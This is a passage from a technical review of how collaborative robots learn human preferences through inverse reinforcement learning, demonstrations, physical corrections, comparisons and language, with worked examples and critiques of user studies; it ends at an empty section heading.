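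The program then learned a separate reward for each type, using Abbeel and Ng's feature matching rather than maximum entropy. Nikolaidis and colleagues kept only the reward of the policy with the largest share of the resulting mixture, so the mixture's performance guarantee no longer applies.

With a newcomer, the robot starts with a probability for each type and updates it after each of the person's actions. Suppose there are four equally likely types, and the newcomer moves a hand to the left. If people of the first type make this move 60 per cent of the time, the second type 20 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each, the probability that the newcomer is the first type rises from 25 to 60 per cent. A second move to the left raises it to 86 per cent. The robot's planner takes the remaining uncertainty into account, so the robot can wait for more evidence before committing itself. But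 the probabilities always add up to one, so a person who fits none of the types will still look like one of them.

In the experiment, an industrial robot held a box and the person pretended to refinish one side of it with a brush. The robot had to bring the box into a comfortable position. The 36 participants, none of whom had given demonstrations, each directed the robot by voice, worked with a robot that used the learned types and rewards, and worked with one that used types and rewards an expert had written and adjusted several times. The analysis covers 30 people, because two left questions unanswered and the researchers removed four others at random to keep the groups equal.

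People agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they directed it by voice. They also found it more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's. Completion times averaged 103 seconds with the learned rewards, 107 with voice control and 111 with the expert's rewards, but these differences were not statistically significant. Times varied much less with the learned rewards than with voice control, with standard deviations of 8 and 33 seconds respectively.

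Each person worked from four positions around the box, and the benefit depended on the position. The learned system was significantly faster than voice control in two positions, where people struggled to work out how to turn the box. In another, a few simple commands were enough and voice control was significantly faster. The best position for the box depended largely on where the researchers had asked the person to stand, so the study shows that a robot can recognise a situation quickly, but gives weaker evidence that workers fall into a few stable types. Several participants preferred to stay in control, and some complained of unnecessary robot movements.

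### Predicting where a partner will reach

A robot that knows which part a person wants next still doesn't know how the person's arm will move to reach it. In *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson used a learned reward to predict the whole movement. They recorded two people standing side by side and placing coloured balls on pegs in the same space, each following a separate plan. From the recording, they took seven of one person's reaching motions.

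Their model of the upper body and right arm has 23 joint variables, far too many to compute exact sums over paths. They therefore used a path-integral method, with 700 random variations on each recorded motion, and discarded any that hit an obstacle. Eight features measure smoothness, and 16 measure distances between points on the two people's bodies. A motion planner then uses the learned feature weights to predict new movements.

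Mainprice and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one motion at a time, fitting the weights to the other six and predicting the one left out. With the learned weights, the average mismatch between predicted and actual motion was 31.0, measured by summing the distances between corresponding joints. The mismatch was 34.1 for a planner that ignored the partner and 65.0 for one with equal, hand-tuned weights on all the distances. The learned weights were therefore only about 9 per cent better than ignoring the partner, and on some motions the simpler planner did better. Most of the learned weight was on smoothness, which suggests that these two people paid little attention to their exact distance from each other.

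The prediction can also account for the partner's movements by replanning every tenth of a second with the partner's current position. This raised the average mismatch slightly, to 35.3. But on an extra motion where the partner got in the way, it reduced the mismatch from 52.9 to 44.9, while the fixed prediction passed through the partner's arm. Replanning would probably help a robot most when a wrong prediction is dangerous.

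These results are preliminary because they come from one pair of people and eight motions, and no robot took part. Mainprice and colleagues point out that a person may keep further away from a robot than from a human coworker. Engineers should therefore be most reluctant to reuse the weights on distance, though the method could learn new ones from people working beside a robot.

### Taking one person's place in a team

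A robot can also learn a job from two people who do it together, and then take over from one of them. Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) did this in *Dec-AIRL* for a sorting line where two workers pick up onions, inspect them, throw the blemished ones into a bin and put the rest back. The workers have to avoid reaching for the same onion or putting onions back at the same time.

Dec-AIRL extends AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, to a team with a shared reward. Earlier team methods assume that each member can see the complete state, but a robot may not see a blemish on the side of the onion that faces its partner. If it wrongly predicts that the partner will throw the onion away, it may put its own onion down just as the partner does the same. Dec-AIRL uses the complete state to evaluate the team's behaviour during training, but each member's policy depends only on what that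 member can observe. In the onion task, each policy covers 96 local states and six actions.

The training data were 40 recordings of four pairs of people sorting onions, with ten onions per recording. The table compares the learned policies with two earlier methods, multi-agent AIRL and Co-GAIL. It gives the number of conflicts over 2,304 task states and the results of five sessions in which a real robot arm sorted ten onions per session with a person.

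| Team | Conflicts | Blemished onions removed | Removed onions that were blemished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | 100% | 80% |
| Dec-AIRL | 27 | 75% | 60% |
| Multi-agent AIRL | 96 | 60% | 60% |
| Co-GAIL | 153 | not tested | not tested |

The reduction in conflicts is large and supports limiting each policy to what its owner can see. The physical sessions are much weaker evidence. The difference between 75 and 60 per cent is about one onion per session, and the human partners were laboratory members who followed a fixed routine. The published scores for these sessions also measure sorting rather than how often the robot and the person got in each other's way.

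Sengadu Suresh and colleagues also simulated a robot that feeds a patient, with a small error in the robot's information about the patient's position. Dec-AIRL averaged 7 unwanted contacts per meal, compared with 12 and 19 for the earlier methods and 4 for the simulated expert. It needed 35 steps, while the earlier methods needed more than 130.

In both tasks the robot runs the learned policy directly instead of using the reward to plan in a new setting. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues deliberately left out the version of the reward that is meant to transfer, because that version requires strong assumptions. The system is therefore closer to skillfully imitating a team member than to transferring a preference, and a new sorting-line layout might well require new recordings.

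### What 86 users thought of a robot that learned their order

Weitian Wang, who co-authored both the 2019 model and TC-IRL, also worked on a much larger user study of a related system. In *A Multifaceted User Study for the Teaching-Learning-Prediction-Collaboration Framework*, Obidat, Modery and colleagues asked 86 people to assemble five wooden letters that spell "ROBOT". The system, TLPC, has a similar name to the 2019 model but uses neither inverse reinforcement learning nor a reward function. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network for sequences, locates the parts in the camera images. The program then builds a finite-state machine, essentially a map of the arrangements it has seen and the moves between them.

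There are 120 orders in which to pick up five letters. Each participant taught the robot two preferred orders, and the robot then helped by handing over the letter it predicted they would want next. For comparison, participants also worked with a robot preprogrammed with a set of common orders. That robot stopped if it didn't recognise the person's order.

Participants rated both robots on a nine-point scale. The table shows how many points higher the learning robot scored on average. All the differences were statistically significant.

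| Question | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Task efficiency | 1.6 |
| Fluency of the collaboration | 1.49 |
| Reduction in programming effort | 1.47 |
| Sociability | 1.2 |
| Comfort | 0.94 |
| Response speed | 0.86 |
| Safety | 0.81 |

Participants clearly preferred a robot that had learned their order to one that might stop halfway. But a robot that stops is likely to score lower on every question, so the ratings don't show how much the learning contributed. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that kept going after an unfamiliar start, by asking the person or offering the nearest letter. Participants also rated the learning robot before the other one, which may have affected the scores.

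The safety result concerns how safe people felt, not contact forces or distances, which need separate tests. The study is also not evidence for MaxEnt IRL, though it could easily be miscited as such because the names are similar. A state machine can only repeat transitions that someone has shown it. That is enough for five letters and two fixed habits, and using one is simpler than fitting a reward.

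### Assistance without a learned reward

Other recent systems help with assembly without using inverse reinforcement learning. *Learn How to Assist Humans Through Human Teaching and Robot Learning* (2022) describes a robot that helps a person build a model car, using a deep network that takes the context of the task into account. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a mobile robot adapts the time and place of a handover to the user's upper-body movements, which it learned to interpret through supervised learning. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that assembles electrical connectors with a person. The person aligns the two halves of each connector, working through the connectors in any order, and the robot tracks which one they are working on so that it can press others together in the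 meantime.

The most ambitious of these alternatives trains one large network to do everything. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) taught vision-language-action models to hand over parts and tools, using 100 demonstrations per task in which one person did the assembly while another steered the robot. The network received images from two ordinary cameras and the position of the gripper, without motion capture or a list of which tool fits which part. One task was to help assemble a small chair, which people could put together in two orders. A model already trained on general robot tasks completed all ten trials with a person it had not seen in training. A model trained only on the chair learned just one of the orders, although the demonstrations covered both equally.

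These networks sometimes offer the tool too early because they predict 16 actions at once, which cover 1.6 seconds of a demonstration. If the person in a recording holds out a hand half a second after a certain image, the network learns to associate that image, which shows someone still at work, with a movement that includes the start of a handover. When a person sat still for five minutes, a robot that carried out 12 actions before checking the cameras again averaged 7 premature handovers.

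Xu and colleagues fixed this without retraining. Their program generates several movements and favours those that stay near places where the robot waited in the demonstrations. It multiplies the probability of each movement by exp(λr), where *r* is a reward for staying close and λ sets its strength. MaxEnt IRL uses the same exponential rule, but here the researchers wrote the reward by hand. Premature handovers fell to zero, though the researchers ran only two trials of each version. The average reaction time rose from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

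Sixteen people then assembled a radio with the robot, a task with ten handovers, and all of them finished. The corrected robot, which still carried out 12 actions between checks, was faster and needed fewer restarts than one that checked after every four actions, and 11 of the 16 people preferred it. But it bumped into people's hands eight times, while the robot that checked more often did so once.

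For a station with a few known parts, TC-IRL has the strong advantage of learning from three demonstrations instead of a hundred, and a supervisor can read and change what the robot has learned. A large network is more attractive when parts are hard to describe or the robot must also learn to grasp them. A small reward model could also choose which part to bring while a trained network carries out the handover, but none of these studies tested that combination.

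There is much less evidence of use in factories than in laboratories. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a $50,000 project from July 2024 to June 2026 to assess the commercial potential of a teaching-learning-collaboration system. The project description mentions manufacturing and food processing as possible markets for the system but does not report that any factory has adopted it.

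## Updating the reward while person and robot work together

Most of the systems in the previous section learn from demonstrations before they start helping. But a technician may discover a preference only when the robot is moving nearby, or may change it after a month on the job. A robot that keeps adjusting its reward weights during the work can respond in both cases.

Evidence from joint work is harder to interpret than a demonstration. There is much less of it, because a technician with a job to finish will not carry the same tray forty times to teach the robot. The recordings also contain both partners' actions, so the technician may have paused only because the robot's arm was in the way. And the robot often doesn't know what the technician is trying to do at that moment. Someone who pulls a part to the left may be taking it to the left-hand bench, or to the right-hand one by a route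 they prefer.

### Keeping goals and preferences apart

*Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) studies a task in which a person and a robot arm carry a clothes hanger together. The hanger can hang on a low peg or in either of two places on a rail, and the person decides where it goes next without telling the robot. In the paper's terms, the destination is the person's intention, and how they get it there is their preference, such as whether they turn the hanger before or after lowering it.

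The robot works with two reward functions. The person's reward is a weighted sum of 26 features that depend on the goal ι as well as the state:

R_H(s, ι) = θ·φ(s, ι)

MaxEnt IRL learns these weights. Many of the features describe positions relative to the goal, so a preference learned on the way to one goal can carry over to another.

The researchers wrote the robot's reward by hand, and it never changes. The robot gets −1 when the person counteracts its action or the action has no effect, and −0.33 when it waits when it could have helped. The robot's reward is separate from the person's, unlike in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where both partners have the same reward.

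The two penalties determine how sure the robot must be before it acts. If later steps are ignored, an action that is right with probability *p* has an expected reward of −(1 − *p*), which is better than waiting only if *p* is above 67 per cent. So when two destinations are equally likely and need different actions, the robot waits for the person to lead.

### Inferring the goal during an episode

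Each move of the hanger is one episode. At the start, the robot considers every destination equally likely except the place where the hanger already is, which gets a probability of zero. After each of the person's actions a_H, the robot updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

new b(ι′) ∝ π_H(a_H|s, ι′) × Σ P(ι′|ι) b(ι)

Here π_H is the predicted probability that someone heading for ι′ would take that action, and the sum runs over all the goals the person might have had a moment earlier. The factor P(ι′|ι) allows for a change of mind. The person keeps the same goal with probability 0.95, and the other goals share the remaining 0.05 equally.

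Suppose the hanger starts on the rail and the person pulls it down. The model gives this action a probability of 80 per cent if the person is heading for the peg and 10 per cent if they are heading for either of the other goals. The probability of the peg then rises from 50 to 88 per cent. That of the starting place rises from zero to about half a per cent, so the robot can still recognise a person who turns back.

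For every possible goal, the robot has already computed the value of each of its actions. It averages these values according to its belief:

Q_R(s, a) = Σ b(ι) Q_ι(s, a)

The robot then picks an action at random, with better actions exponentially more likely, because some variety speeds up learning. To keep it from trying bad actions on a person, van der Spaa and colleagues rule out any action worth less than 0.9 times the best one. If the best action is worth 10, the robot will not try any action worth less than 9.

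That formula works only for positive values. With penalties like those above, the best action might be worth −10. The threshold would then be 0.9 times −10, or −9, which even the best action fails to meet. Subtracting a fixed margin from the best action's value instead would avoid this problem. Another option in the paper is to require every action to be at least as good as a simple fallback policy. For the hanger, the fallback is to grasp it at the start, support the arm's own weight while the person leads, and let go at the end.

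If the person pulls against the robot, the arm gradually stops resisting, so the person always decides where the hanger goes.

### Updating the reward after the episode

Once the hanger is in place, the program can identify the person's goal and takes a single gradient step, changing θ by 0.1 times the difference between the observed and expected feature counts for that goal. The expected counts come from a model in which the robot also acts, so the update can account for the robot's usual influence on what happened.

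The recording may still contain the robot's mistakes. If the robot pulled the hanger the wrong way and the person brought it back, the path includes that detour. The program removes such loops by deleting everything between two visits to the same state. It would also delete a loop the person made on purpose.

The robot uses the new weights to update its prediction of what the person will do, then replans its own actions. The prediction also requires an assumption about what the person expects from the robot. Van der Spaa and colleagues assume that the person knows the robot's latest policy, and acknowledge that this overestimates what the person can know. Assuming instead that the person expects random actions from the robot would make it much harder to learn a plan that relies on the robot doing its part.

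### Results with people and in simulation

Twenty-four people aged 19 to 77 moved the hanger nine times with this system, called the Learner, and nine times with an Imitator. The Imitator repeats the action most recently taken in the same state when the task began from the same place. Half the people used the Learner first. Each person chose the order in which to move the hanger across, lower it and turn it.

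The researchers used the episodes recorded with the Learner to calculate which actions plain MaxEnt IRL would have chosen; no participant worked with the plain method.

The Learner chose at least as many correct actions as the Imitator in seven of the nine episodes, and overall it chose no more wrong actions than the Imitator or plain MaxEnt IRL. The Imitator did best in the third episode, which had the same start and goal as the first. Plain MaxEnt IRL chose more correct actions than the Imitator in most episodes, but it also chose more wrong actions in all but one episode.

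Participants found the task easier with the Learner (p = 0.006) and felt that it supported their intentions better (p = 0.007). They also gave significantly higher ratings to their trust in it, its understanding of their preferences and their own performance. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers ran twelve one-sided tests and a strict correction for that number would require p below about 0.004.

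The Learner didn't reduce physical effort. People generally exerted more total force when the robot was more active, even if its actions were correct. Many people found the robot's straight-line movements unnatural, and several wanted it to move faster.

The simulations used a larger task with 36 states, in which a person and a robot move a wheel between a rack and two stands. When the person always followed their preference, the Learner settled into its final behaviour within four to eight episodes. The Imitator kept making one wrong move every second episode, at the point where the person's path first revealed the goal. Plain MaxEnt IRL took longer to reach the Imitator's level when the person preferred the direct route, and did slightly worse when the person preferred a detour.

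With a waiting penalty of 0.25, the Learner learned to wait at the point where the person's path revealed the goal. When the penalty was high enough, it guessed instead. This fits the earlier calculation, because guessing between two equally likely goals incurs an average penalty of 0.5.

The Learner uses the same kind of update as plain maximum entropy, so these comparisons are not evidence against the method. The plain version assumed that both partners always take matching actions, and it guessed the goal from how often each goal had occurred before. The improvement came from inferring the goal from the person's actions and modelling the person separately from the robot.

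### Learning from a push

The hanger robot updates its reward only at the end of an episode, but other robots can update theirs during the motion, when a person pushes the arm. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its plan, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) developed the method further.

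The program first has to turn a brief force into a complete path. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push while keeping both ends in place, as if the path were an elastic band. Suppose there are five points between the start and the goal, and a push moves the middle one by 15 centimetres. Its two neighbours then move by 10 centimetres and the outer two by 5. The program treats the result as the path the person wanted and updates the weights:

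new θ = old θ + α(features of corrected path − features of planned path)

If the corrected path has fewer steps close to a person, the weight on closeness goes down. The robot then replans the whole path with the new weight, so it will also keep its distance from a second person further along, even though the push was not about that person. A robot that only bent its path in response to the push would not do this. In a simulation, the learning robot needed four corrections before it could carry a cup around a laptop without further help, and a robot that only bent its path needed more.

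This rule is an approximation to a maximum-entropy model. In the model, the probability of a correction grows exponentially with the reward of the corrected path and falls with its distance from the plan, because pushing takes effort. The exact formula requires a sum over all possible corrections, which is too slow to compute during a motion. Losey and colleagues replace the sum with the weight of the planned path alone. If θ₀ stands for the initial weights, the best estimate of θ is then the one that maximises

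θ·Σ(features of corrected path − features of planned path) − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2α

where the sum runs over all corrections so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The second term is a prior that keeps θ close to the initial weights, and α is the variance of that prior. An engineer who has little confidence in the initial weights should therefore choose a larger α.

A full solution would also let the robot take actions to learn more about the person. Losey and colleagues leave this out by planning as if the robot were about to learn the true weights. In a simulation with two possible values of θ, their rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a more complete solution.

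Ten people then tested the method on a seven-joint arm that carried a cup in three tasks. The robot was not initially told to keep the cup upright, carry it low over the table or avoid a laptop. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot than one that returned to its plan after each push. On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.8, but they did not find it more predictable.

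The large differences were unsurprising because the other robot could not learn. The researchers also chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants in advance, and each task had only one wrong weight.

### How a push can teach the wrong thing

In the earlier example of the three carrying routes, route A takes two time steps, both close to the person. Route B takes three steps, one of them close, and route C takes five steps, none of them close. The fitted weights were −2.48 for length and −4.28 for closeness. Suppose the robot varies its routes in the same proportions as the technician and happens to set off along A. The technician pushes it onto C, which adds three time steps and removes two close steps. With α = 0.5, the new weights are

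θ = (−2.48, −4.28) + 0.5 × (3, −2) = (−0.98, −5.28)

The predicted share of carries that follow route C jumps from 30 to 96 per cent.

The technician probably wanted more distance and put up with the longer route to get it. But the rule treats every difference between the two paths as something the technician wanted, so it also cuts the penalty on time by 60 per cent. A close step was as bad as 1.7 time steps before the push and is as bad as 5.4 after it, so the robot will make a five-step detour to avoid a single close step while the technician waits for the tray. Changing only the closeness weight would have made a close step as bad as 2.1 time steps and put the share of route C at 56 per cent.

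Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. In their experiments, it often happened because the arm was hard to handle. For example, a person who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup. Their remedy is to update only one weight per correction, the weight of the feature that changed the most.

The rule's choice depends on the units. In raw counts, the push from A to C changes length by 3 and closeness by 2, so the rule would pick length, which is the wrong feature. Losey and colleagues avoid such problems by scaling the features to be equally sensitive. In the carrying example, an engineer could divide each change by the feature's standard deviation across carries, which is 1.02 for length and 0.6 for closeness. The changes are then 2.9 and 3.3, so the rule narrowly picks closeness.

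In simulations with a clumsy person, the one-weight rule reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. Twelve people then compared it with the original rule on the real arm. The robot carried the cup too high in both tasks, and in one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table shows the one-weight rule's results relative to the original.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
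|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final cup angle | Better | Better |
| Final height | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The one-weight rule therefore protected what the robot already had right, but could make it harder to fix a single error. The amount of force and the interaction time did not differ significantly between the rules. Participants felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-weight rule, but the researchers had told them how each rule worked, which may have influenced their answers.

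Updating the reward after every push works poorly when several pushes belong together. A technician might push the arm up to clear a box and then down again on the other side. A robot that handles the pushes one at a time first learns that the technician prefers a high path and then that they prefer a low one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that accounts for how corrections are related.

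The push rule also cannot learn preferences about timing. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation* (2024), van der Spaa addresses this by using corrections in which the person guides the arm along a different path. The program finds the best path first and then the best speed along it, so people can teach path and speed preferences together or separately.

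### Step size and forgetting

With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the push from A to C raises the share of route C only to 50 per cent. A step size above 0.83 makes the weight on length positive, and the robot then prefers the longer of two otherwise equal routes. A simple safeguard is to forbid weights whose sign makes no sense for the task.

The best step size also depends on the rest of the system. Van der Spaa and colleagues used 0.1 for the Learner but had to reduce it to 0.03 for plain MaxEnt IRL, because larger steps made learning unstable.

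The push rule adds every correction to the initial weights in full, so a push from last year counts as much as one from this morning. An engineer could let old corrections fade by multiplying the accumulated change by 0.9 at the start of each shift, which would halve a correction's effect in about seven shifts. This would also erase preferences that the technician still has but had no reason to repeat.

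The hanger study shows this kind of loss. People who started from the rail lowered the hanger first only when they were heading for the peg, and the robot's estimate of that preference weakened during the episodes between those trips. Occasional trips to the peg kept it from disappearing. In the eighth episode, participants turned back halfway. The robot handled the change during the episode, but the update afterwards treated the final goal as the goal of the whole episode, and the estimates got noticeably worse.

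A robot that starts with a better model of the user's preferences has less to learn during the task. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained a large network on simulated users to produce initial weights for a small model. During the task, only the small model changes, after each correction from the user. In a simulation of putting household objects away, it did about as well as a continually retrained large network with a fraction of the computation, whether preferences stayed fixed or drifted. The study involved no real users, so it is unclear how well the initial weights would suit them.

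### Several partners

A single set of weights is a poor fit for a robot that works with several people. If one technician pushes the arm from A to C and a colleague on the next shift pushes it from C back to A, the second update returns the weights to their original values, and both people have to correct the robot again the next day.

The obvious solution is to keep separate weights for each person, all starting from a shared estimate. A newcomer could start with the weights of the most similar type of worker, as in the study by Nikolaidis and colleagues. A person's weights may not carry over between teams, because preferences also depend on the partner and on the particular cooperation, as van der Spaa points out. The hanger and cup studies tested one person at a time, so they provide no evidence about a robot that helps two people at once.

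### When each side adapts to the other

People change their behaviour as the robot changes its own. Suppose the robot happens to deliver parts on the left, and the technician gets used to reaching there. A program that treats each reach to the left as a free choice will assign a higher and higher probability to the technician preferring the left, even though the robot's deliveries caused the habit.

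The push rule avoids this error because it changes nothing unless the person intervenes. The Learner is more vulnerable because its recordings include stretches where the person simply followed the robot, and the update can treat the robot's choices as the person's. In simulations where the person was passive 20 per cent of the time, the Learner still learned the preferences almost as fast. Someone who follows the robot nearly all the time would be a harder test. As a precaution, the robot can wait now and then so that the person has to choose.

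*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this mutual influence into the learning problem. In one example, a robot opens doors for a person in a maze. The person can only take paths the robot has opened, so the person's movements reflect the robot's decisions as well as the destination.

The algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop estimates the person's reward from interactions with the current version of the robot. The outer loop changes the robot's behaviour to improve the robot's own reward, taking into account how the estimate of the person's reward would change in response. The robot then collects new interactions, because in the old ones the person was reacting to a robot that behaved differently. The person's and robot's rewards can be the same, opposed or anything in between.

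Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of outer rounds. Making the bound ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many rounds, and each round requires fresh interactions. This could be practical in simulation but would be tedious for a technician. The model also assumes that the person's behaviour follows predictably from the two rewards, which leaves out slowly acquired habits.

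There is little evidence on how such loops develop at work. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for studies that measured effects on both the robot and the person, and found 20 from 2020 to 2025. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Only one measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt.

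### Corrections, comparisons and language

Instead of pushing the robot, a technician can compare two paths and say which is better. The usual model is the exponential rule again, applied to just two options. Under the fitted weights, routes A and C have probabilities of 10 and 30 per cent, so the model expects the technician to prefer C to A three times in four. If the technician does prefer C, the answer is no great surprise, and the update is only a quarter of the one for a push:

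new θ = old θ + α × 0.25 × (features of C − features of A)

The table compares three ways the robot can learn that the technician favours route C. All three start from the same weights and use α = 0.5.

| Evidence | New weights | Predicted share of C |
|---|---|---|
| The technician demonstrates C once | (−1.73, −4.68) | 76% |
| The technician pushes the arm from A to C | (−0.98, −5.28) | 96% |
| The technician says that C is better than A | (−2.11, −4.53) | 56% |

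The push has the largest effect partly because its update rule uses an approximation that ignores how well the current weights already explain the choice. The difference is smaller if the robot starts on B, its best route. A push from B to C then raises the share of C to 85 per cent, and a statement that C is better than B raises it to 71 per cent. Giving the push some extra influence is reasonable because the effort may show that the technician feels strongly, but an engineer should choose the step size for each type of evidence separately.

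A technician can compare recorded paths from a safe distance, without handling a heavy arm. However, someone has to select informative pairs, and a single answer does not show which feature mattered. Coroiu and colleagues also found that the options offered can strongly affect the answers.

In a virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback reflected how safe people felt more accurately when they gave it whenever they wanted than when the system requested it. This favours corrections over scheduled questions, although the experiment concerned how a robot moves around people and did not involve pushing a robot arm.

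A robot can also combine different types of evidence. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that accepts any of these three types of feedback at every round. Earlier methods that combined several types needed either prior knowledge of the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best path. *Unified Learning* uses a neural-network reward that needs no prior knowledge of the tasks. The method can learn, for example, that a robot assembling a chair should carry the legs upright.

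Words are particularly useful for finding out what someone wants to make. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system that helps a person cook. A request such as "something healthy" fits many dishes, and the ingredients the person fetches narrow them down. BALI uses a language model to maintain and update a list of likely dishes, and looks a few steps ahead to choose a helpful action. It asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the last question and then gradually falls.

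Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions without giving the robot a list of possible dishes. The table shows the average number of unnecessary steps the robot took per session.

| Method | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|
| Language only, small model | 13.1 |
| Language only, larger model | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 |
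| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.1 |

Combining words with actions accounted for most of the improvement. The robot asked few questions, about two per session. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the researchers tried the system with real people only three times.

BALI identifies the dish but does not estimate how much the person cares about one feature relative to another, which a push can help show. It is also slow. In the real trials, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, whereas a push can change an arm's path while the arm is still moving.

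## When the robot should follow, question or set aside a correction

Under the push rule in the previous section, the robot learns from every push. In a workshop, however, a push may also be an accident, a mistake or a response to an emergency. The robot must therefore decide whether to give way now and, separately, whether to change its reward weights afterwards.

Giving way to a push usually does little harm because it affects one carry for a few seconds, but weights learned from the push affect every later carry, including those beside people who never touched the arm. A robot can therefore give way to almost any push and still be selective about what it learns.

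| What happened | During the motion | Reward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson: the technician moves the arm onto a wider route | Give way | Update |
| Accident: an elbow catches the arm | Give way, then return to the plan | Leave alone |
| Error: a trainee steers the tray towards a blocked aisle | Slow down and ask | Leave alone unless the technician confirms |
| Emergency: someone shoves the arm away from a colleague who has stumbled | Give way and stop | Leave alone, and record the event |

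All four events can produce the same reading on the arm's force sensors, which makes them hard to tell apart. Protective stops must work regardless of how the robot classifies the push.

### Measuring how well the features explain a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a way for a robot to estimate whether it understands an input at all. They add a number β to the maximum-entropy formula:

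P(τ) ∝ exp(βθ·f(τ))

The weights θ now have a fixed length of 1, so they describe only the trade-off between features. β measures how consistently the person follows that trade-off. The robot keeps a probability for each combination of θ and β and updates it by Bayes' rule. If β is probably low for every θ, none of the trade-offs the robot can represent explains what the person did.

Suppose a loose cable lies across route B, and the technician guides the arm around it on a fourth route, D. D takes five time steps, two of them close to the person. None of the other routes is longer or has more close steps, so no penalties on length and closeness can make D the best choice. D's probability under the model is highest, at 25 per cent, when β is zero and all four routes are equally likely. But every θ then gives the same probabilities, so the robot learns nothing about θ from this carry.

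Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient motion, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance no feature measured, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights θ.

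The method failed when a listed feature coincided with the missing one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. It was less confident with all 12 demonstrations, because some of the others did not avoid the laptop.

The full calculation is too slow to run during a motion. For pushes, the robot instead compares the actual push *u* with the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed the features by the same amount:

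estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. In a simplified case, only downward force changes the height of the cup. If someone pushes with 10 newtons downwards and 2 sideways, the squared force of the whole push is 4 more than that of its downward part alone. If they push with 2 newtons downwards and 10 sideways, the difference is 100 and the estimate of β is 25 times lower. The second person probably wanted something other than a lower cup.

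The robot converts this estimate into a probability *p* that its features explain the push, using previous pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies the usual change in the weights by *p*, although the exact rule is slightly more complicated because *p* also depends on how well the new weights fit. If *p* is 0.1, the earlier push from route A to route C raises the predicted share of C from 30 to 40 per cent, rather than to 96 per cent.

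Twelve other people tested the rule by correcting the height or angle of a cup that the arm was carrying. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, the new rule produced paths significantly closer to the correct one than the ordinary push rule did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not report that the robot understood them or completed the task better.

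That is a reasonable result for a method that only limits damage. The experiments used a few features and fixed object positions, and the researchers showed participants the correct path in advance. A low β also does not show whether a feature is missing, the push was clumsy or the behavioural model is wrong.

### Asking about a missing feature

Setting a push aside protects the weights but can leave the problem that prompted it uncorrected. A robot that ignored the people who kept the cup away from their bodies would go on carrying coffee too close to them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task should stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every θ. Their user study tested only the reduced learning, not the request for clarification.

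A question is more useful if the answer can repair the feature list. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let the robot ask for a "feature trace". To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person needn't give any numbers, because the robot assumes only that the feature's value falls along the trace. A trace of ten states therefore provides 45 pairwise comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from several such traces, and the robot then fits the feature's weight from corrections or demonstrations.

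On a real seven-joint arm, the method learned features close to the true ones. The resulting rewards usually worked better in new situations than those of a network that learned everything from demonstrations. Novices, working online with a simulated arm, could also teach useful features, but the advantage was less clear with their noisier traces. Some features, such as slowing down near objects, are harder to demonstrate this way.

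Asking also helps when the stated goal may be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a planner that can ask users what they expect, but its tests used standard planning problems and no robots.

### When following every order is worse

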